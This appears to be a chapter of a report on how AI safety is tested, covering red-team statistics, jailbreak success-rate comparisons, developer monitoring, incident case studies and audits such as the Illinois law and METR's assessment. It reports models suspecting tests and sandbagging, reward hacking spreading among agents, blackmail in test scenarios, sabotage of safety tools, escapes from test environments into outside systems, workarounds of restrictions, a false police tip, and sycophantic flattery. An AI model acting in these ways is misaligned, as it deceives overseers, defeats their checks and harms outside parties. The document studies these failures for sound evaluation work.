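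To estimate a rate, testers need prompts that represent the use they care about, and benchmark prompts often don't. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On one measure of similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.19 with each other but only 0.055 with the real messages. Some difference is expected, since most users aren't trying to cause harm, and the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so people outside the companies can't easily check. A test that finds no failures therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those tested, unless testers have reason to think other prompts would give the same result.

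### How much 520 clean prompts rule out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts of a certain kind, and testers send it n such prompts, chosen independently. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

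(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one in 174. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if a service received a million prompts of the tested kind a day, a rate just under the bound would mean about 5,700 harmful answers daily. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

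### How far a result should change someone's mind

The bound separates rates that fit a clean result from rates that don't. Kaur also uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how strongly a result favours one possibility over another. This ratio is the chance of the result if the model is the worse of two possibilities, divided by the chance of the same result if the model is the better one. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours the better possibility.

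Suppose a developer says it has halved a model's harm rate from 0.001 to 0.0005. An outsider who considers the two rates equally likely runs 520 prompts.

| Result | Chance if the rate is 0.001 | Chance if the rate is 0.0005 | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's belief in the worse rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| One harmful answer | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 | 61% |

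Neither result should change the outsider's mind much. Finding no harmful answers is the most likely outcome under either rate. Finding one is somewhat stronger evidence, but it is also quite probable under both rates.

When harm is more common, finding no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than finding one. If 520 prompts are used to distinguish a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 0.5% rate, finding none multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. Finding one still multiplies them by nearly seven, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. With the same number of prompts, the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about one in 750 and the lower rate is half that.

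Kaur uses the same formula to calculate how many clean prompts would move the odds tenfold towards the halved rate. It takes 458 when the worse rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, then for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a test with no failures can't double the odds in favour of the halved rate. Kaur argues that for any danger this rare, regulators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and ask for other evidence. Kaur doesn't say that any particular danger is this rare, since the rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

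How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe, needs evidence that shifts those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts, and about 92,000 if it would fail on 0.01%.

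These figures depend heavily on which two rates are compared. Kaur chose a halving because safety reports claim that improvement most often and because a rate is hard to distinguish from half that rate. If the outsider were choosing between rates of 1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean prompts would shift the odds by a factor of more than 100. The 0.77 is a good reason to be wary of claims of modest improvement in rare harms, but it doesn't apply to every comparison that uses 520 clean prompts.

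### When the tester adapts

When a red teamer adapts each prompt to the previous answer, the prompts aren't independent trials, so Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To repeat it, another tester must start without knowing what the first one learned. Counting a hundred connected prompts as a hundred trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

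The calculation then needs the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Suppose these are 90% and 10%. The campaign would then fail 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 90% of the time against a safe one, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.001. If the attack were strong enough to succeed 85% of the time even against a safe model, five failed campaigns in a row would provide slightly less evidence than one failure in the first case. If the two probabilities were equal, a failure would provide no evidence about which kind of model the testers had faced.

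A successful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine in the first case, but by only about 1.06 in the second. Success in the second case still proves that the breach can happen, and the developer should fix the flaw, but it is only weak evidence that the model is less safe than an ordinary one.

Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the structure, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the chance of success against an unsafe model, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. The chance of success against a safe model is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that the model is safe.

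### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition because researchers count success in different ways.

The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a study by Huang and colleagues of two ways to get past the safeguards of the model Llama 2. The new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the older one on 31%. For the older method, the researchers generated one answer to each request. For the new one, they generated eight answers at each of 49 model settings and kept the answer that looked most harmful, so the method had 392 chances per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent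 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another.

To test how much repetition alone could achieve, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any disguise, to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each and with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different automatic judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the specialised attacks' apparent power may come from the number of tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more tries lower a model's score, because it has to succeed on every one.

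The other condition is accuracy. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answered it would have counted as unsafe. The judge's errors can also make one system look worse than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge tends to raise false alarms about one system and miss failures by the other, their measured failure rates could be 60% and 46%.

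### Whether the trials are independent

The rule of three and Kaur's benchmark calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial. But benchmarks often contain many prompts made from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 274 and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%. Kaur offers this as a rough correction.

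*Humanity's First Exam* gives an idea of realistic values of ρ. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues found a ρ of 0.09 to 0.20 within their families of four puzzles. If 520 safety prompts clustered to the same degree, they would count as between 325 and 409 independent prompts, and the bound would lie between 0.7% and 0.9%. This is only a guide, because right answers to simple puzzles may not cluster like refusals of harmful requests.

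Repeated tries at the same prompt add less information than independent tries would. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If all 16 tries at a family had been independent, it would have passed about 49% of families. It passed 80.5% because its mistakes were concentrated on the same questions. Kaur finds a similar problem in Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported four failures among 328 prompts but had collected five answers to each, 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a failure, but not the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience.

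Agents that work together can influence each other directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A tester who let agents see each other's work but counted each agent as a separate trial would get a very misleading margin of error.

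### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations also assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish testing from use more often than they used to, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In November 2026, for example, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). AISI tested a pre-release version and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

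A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. But suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognised 96% of 520 prompts as tests and behaved well on those only because it had recognised them. Only about 21 prompts would then show its normal behaviour, and finding no failures would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 13%, not 0.57%. More prompts of the same kind would help very little if the model recognised them just as often. Kaur notes that a model's suspicion that it is being tested also undermines the use of a reference model. If testers can draw a dangerous ability out of the reference model but the model under test hides its own, they will put too much weight on having found nothing.

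Models that try to game a test don't always succeed. Forkast describes a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the test, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring, and its strategy didn't help it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from a successful attack much less. If a red teamer gets a correct recipe for a poison out of a model, the recipe works even if the model suspected a test.

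## Testing and review done by developers during development

Developers also find many flaws without formally testing a model or needing anyone to act as an attacker. Their engineers inspect training data, watch training runs, check each other's code and read records of what a model did. Colleagues and customers report other problems after using the model for ordinary work.

### Data, training runs and the inside of a model

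An engineer who inspects training data filters a huge collection of documents down to a smaller one and counts what the filters removed. A filter might be a program that deletes anything shaped like a credit-card number. The engineer reads samples of what the filters kept and removed, but filters catch only what somebody thought to look for. They also tend to check documents one at a time, so they can miss documents that are harmless alone but do damage in bulk.

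Anthropic ran into this problem when it investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests with fictional dilemmas. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. A filter for private data or illegal images would have let such text through. The investigators knew what to look for in the data only because a test had already exposed the behaviour.

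Engineers monitor a training run through graphs and alarms based on the error rate and the average reward, the score the model earns for its answers. They may overlook a flaw that raises the score, such as a model learning to fool the checks on its coding tasks, because the rising reward looks like progress. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. To catch such changes early, developers have to test the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic first did this with its Claude 4 models, according to a statement quoted in Feedbagel's *Reducing Agentic Misalignment*.

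Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. They look for patterns that accompany a particular idea or behaviour, then strengthen or weaken them to see whether the model acts differently. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that an Anthropic team found a pattern it labelled "desperation" in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. This method could reveal problems that don't show in the model's answers. But researchers can easily miss a pattern they have no label for, and the method doesn't detect faults outside the model, such as a badly configured server.

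### Code review and regression tests

In a code review, a second engineer reads a change before it goes live and either approves it or asks for corrections. A reviewer may notice a missing check or a test that compares the wrong files. Reviewers are worse at spotting errors that arise only when several programs interact, like the one in the Therac-25. They can confirm that a new reward signal calculates what its author intended, but they can't determine from that what a model will learn from it.

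Regression tests run the same stored prompts on two versions of a model, but the totals can hide changes in which prompts fail. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 2,000 prompts and the new one fails 45. The new version may have corrected five failures and introduced ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The team has little evidence that the new version is worse overall, but it should still read the ten new failures because one of them could be serious. Regression tests also don't check for flaws that nobody has yet encountered or imagined.

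### Reading transcripts

Reviewers use transcripts to list cases to investigate and sometimes to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Developers have far more transcripts than people could read, so they use programs for most of the review.

In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic did this because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

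Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff discovered the batch in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in there. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, found the four known cases again and found no others as serious.

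A search like this can fail at each step. Someone may leave transcripts out of the collection, as happened in July. A scan for web addresses will miss a biased answer that doesn't contain one. The reviewing model can misjudge a transcript, and people can check only a fraction of its decisions. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

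Reading so many records turns up rare behaviour. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card gives rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 30,000 independent outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour once, and at least 1.5 million for the second.

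### Use by staff and customers

Employees who use a new model for their own work report whatever annoys or worries them, but they are a poor sample of the public. They probably know more than most people about where such models go wrong, and few of them will ask an unreleased model for help in a personal crisis.

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. Engineers often call the small group a "canary". If the developer assigns users at random, as in an uplift study, the release is also an A/B test. The developer learns only about what it measures, such as how often people press thumbs-up or come back the next day. The test may also be too small or too short to show a rare or slow harm.

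Complaints cover the widest range of uses because anyone can complain about anything. But they are anecdotes, so engineers still have to work out whether several share a cause. Users also can't complain about harm they don't notice, and they may not complain about a flaw they enjoy, such as flattery.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the sycophancy was a flaw even under a strict reading of the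 definition.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company checked an update before release. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

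The new version did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test at this stage tracked sycophancy. OpenAI normally red-teams frontier models and products with risky new features, but it mentions no red teaming of this update.

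The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model felt slightly off. But sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

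The measures in OpenAI's A/B test included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model more agreeable. Testing more users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but it would still not have shown whether the model was flattering them.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, then monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback and monitoring after release therefore confirmed the flaw that the testers had sensed. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even without a precise measurement.

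### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Between August and early September 2025, some Claude users received worse answers than usual, although nobody had retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to the software and machines that run the models.

The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. After engineers made a routine change on August 29 to how they spread work between servers, the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing.

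The second bug, on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that rarely fit. A user who asked a question in English could get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious errors.

The third bug affected how Claude chooses each piece of text. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next piece and picks from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable piece sometimes disappeared from the list because parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable pieces, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even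 switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. A code reviewer would probably have had trouble spotting the fault because it was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

Before each of these changes, Anthropic would ordinarily have relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and release to a canary group. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a benchmark of 500 questions had gone through the affected servers in early August, about four questions would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had answered all four wrongly, its score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a drop of that size. The routing error would not have affected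 a benchmark running on separate machines, and Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

Users noticed the problem, although they could not say what it was. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation. Its privacy rules slowed the work because engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers.

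Red teamers would probably not have done better. A red teamer trying to get forbidden instructions out of Claude might well see a stray Thai word, but would have no reason to record it as a success.

### Claude's actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

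Some of these cases happened in tests and others in ordinary work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one from an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, in which Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token through a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

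The police tip came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer, and submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic provisionally believes the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

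The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says that Anthropic found the problems during a review of its models' past activity that began in July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the police tip in its own test logs on September 28. This was transcript review in the broad sense, because a person or program had to search existing records for the evidence. The police could not have raised the alarm, because they did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it marked as spam in the website's records.

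It is less clear which search found the tip. Anthropic published the result of its search of 481 million transcripts on September 9, almost three weeks before the discovery. It reported then that it had found no other case as serious as the four break-ins, and it considers the website cases much less severe. The search may have included the July 18 transcript without anyone treating it as important, or it may have left that transcript out.

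Monitoring at the time of the test evidently failed to stop the submission or alert anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that separates suspicious actions from permitted ones. It can block an action before it happens and alert a person. It checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. A classifier that checked only for those might have missed the police form, because the test was supposed to use the open web. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the reported cases when it tested them, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

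The tip went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it (October 7 according to the police, October 8 according to Anthropic) and said it did so as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Faster notification alone would have shortened the 81-day delay only slightly, because most of it came before Anthropic found the tip.

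A test can expose a flaw without harming anyone. If Anthropic had put a copy of the police page on an isolated computer, the false tip would have revealed the same flaw in the model, and the police would have received nothing. On the live site, the test also caused an incident, though a minor one because the tip went to spam. The incident revealed a second flaw, this time in the test's instructions, which allowed a model to submit invented material to strangers. A law on reporting incidents could therefore cover the live test but not the isolated one.

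The fault in the test was more obvious in the four earlier break-ins. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it real access. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by the misconfigured test environments.

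### What each activity leaves on file

The table lists the records these activities usually leave. Practice differs between companies, and a serious finding from any activity can lead to a written report.

| Activity | Usual record | Is there a document to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Data inspection | Filters and counts of removed items | Sometimes, if staff write a description of the dataset |
| Monitoring of training | Graphs, alarms and saved copies of the model | Seldom, unless staff write up a problem |
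| Examination of internals | Measurements and research notes | Sometimes, as a research paper |
| Code review | Comments attached to a change | Seldom, only the comments and corrected code |
| Regression tests | Scores for each version | Often, as a table of results |
| Transcript review | Logs and a list of flagged cases | Only if someone investigates and writes them up |
| Internal use | Messages, bug reports and impressions | Seldom |
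| Staged release | Usage figures for each group | Often, as an internal summary for the launch decision |
| User complaints | Support tickets and a corrected bug | Seldom, unless the failure is large |

Planned tests are the easiest to disclose because someone has usually already summarised them. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers pre-release safety tests, reward hacking and an assessment of whether the models had developed unwanted aims. Smaller changes may get much less documentation. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for big launches, but it expected the April update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, did not announce it prominently and later admitted that it had said too little in the release notes.

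When complaints reveal a fault, the public record may be a few lines on a status page. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's first summary of the routing bug, in which the company said that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that a fix was in place. Anthropic published the full explanation about a week later and said it does not typically share so much technical detail. OpenAI also published a short account of the GPT-4o problem before a longer one. In a separate post, Willison (2025) criticised the short version as "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one, comparing it to the reports engineers write after a service fails.

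Both companies chose to write these longer accounts after customers had noticed a problem. If a developer corrects a fault before anyone complains, the only trace may be a changed line of code and a comment beside it. Someone would have to reconstruct what went wrong before the company could disclose it, and this extra work is one reason some people fear that a broad duty would discourage internal testing. Even good records can omit the most useful evidence. If a regulator had asked OpenAI for its test results on April 24, it could have received reassuring scores and no mention of the testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

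## Audits and other outside assessments

An insurer, customer or official who reads a developer's test results has to trust that the developer ran suitable tests and reported them fully. An audit replaces some of that trust with the judgement of an outsider who has examined the developer's records.

### The parts of an audit

The best-known audits are those of company accounts. A bank considering a loan to a firm cannot check every invoice, so it relies on an accountant who has checked a sample. The accountant compares the books with accounting rules set before the work began and signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. If the firm could choose the rules afterwards, it would choose ones that its books satisfied. If the accountant owned shares in the firm, the bank would have reason to doubt the opinion. An audit therefore needs criteria fixed beforehand, evidence, an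 independent auditor, a conclusion, and someone entitled to rely on that conclusion.

Unlike an auditor, a red team needs only a target, such as a recipe that the model should refuse to give, and a record of what happened. Its members may work for the developer, and they report the breaches they achieved without judging the system as a whole. An auditor must always reach a conclusion, even if it is only that the evidence was insufficient to decide.

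In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information, which they would use to verify the companies' claims about safety and security and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper argues that publication alone is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise.

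The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Today's audits therefore leave open the possibility that the company withheld something.

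A developer can also game fixed criteria. If it knows the exact test questions, it can train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to guard against this and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's. One way to guard against gaming would be to publish the standard but keep the questions secret.

### Three kinds of work called audits

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation followed a procedure required by law or by its own policy. The auditor reads policies, minutes and test reports, and interviews staff. This can reveal that engineers skipped a test to meet a deadline, or that nobody had the authority to stop a release. An attack on the model is unlikely to uncover either problem.

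A behaviour audit tests what a system does against a standard. Suppose the hospital that ordered the note-summarising model requires that fewer than one summary in 200 omit an allergy. The auditor draws 1,000 notes at random and checks the model's summaries. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, the auditor can accept at most one faulty summary. Two would raise the upper bound to about 0.63%. This audit directly measures how often summaries omit an allergy, but it doesn't measure other flaws.

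A technical investigation examines one model closely to learn what it can do or why it behaves as it does. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Some researchers call this auditing, as in an experiment where teams searched a model for an objective that colleagues had hidden in it. Investigators can follow unexpected clues and may find flaws that no standard covers. But without agreed criteria, two investigators can agree on what a model does and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

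A compliance audit can pass a flawed system because a developer can complete every step of a procedure and still miss the flaw. Before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran its standard tests and tried the new version on a small group of users. No test tracked sycophancy, but an auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had completed these steps would have found that it had. A developer with a sound model could also fail an audit for publishing a required document late. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

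Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the science is not yet advanced enough for the auditing people are discussing, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to game it. This objection is strongest against behaviour audits, which need something measurable. An auditor can already check whether a company followed its written policy, but a favourable finding means little if the policy depends on measurements that nobody trusts.

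### The audit requirement in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit of the developer's compliance rather than tests of the models.

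The requirement covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer, among other things, to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The definition does not cover ordinary flattery or unequal treatment of dialects.

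*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as covering only the section on frameworks, and the act's wording supports that reading. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer met it.

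Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

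The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior committee will review tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons before each release. The auditor asks for the test results and the committee's minutes. If the committee met after the release, the auditor has found a deviation. But if the committee met on time, the developer kept its promise, even if the committee approved the model based on poor tests. A competent auditor might notice that the tests were poor, but the act does not require the auditor to run better ones.

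The act lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the developer writes much of the standard it must meet. This gives the developer a reason to promise less, because each added commitment is something else for the auditor to check.

One clause in the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with this clause would have to compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence, and could find an undisclosed flaw in a model in the process.

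Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. However, the act exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain them.

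### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They wanted to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and repair flaws in each model. They did not attack a model or check whether Anthropic had followed a rule.

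Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

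METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends partly on the choice of analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

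Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that they included METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

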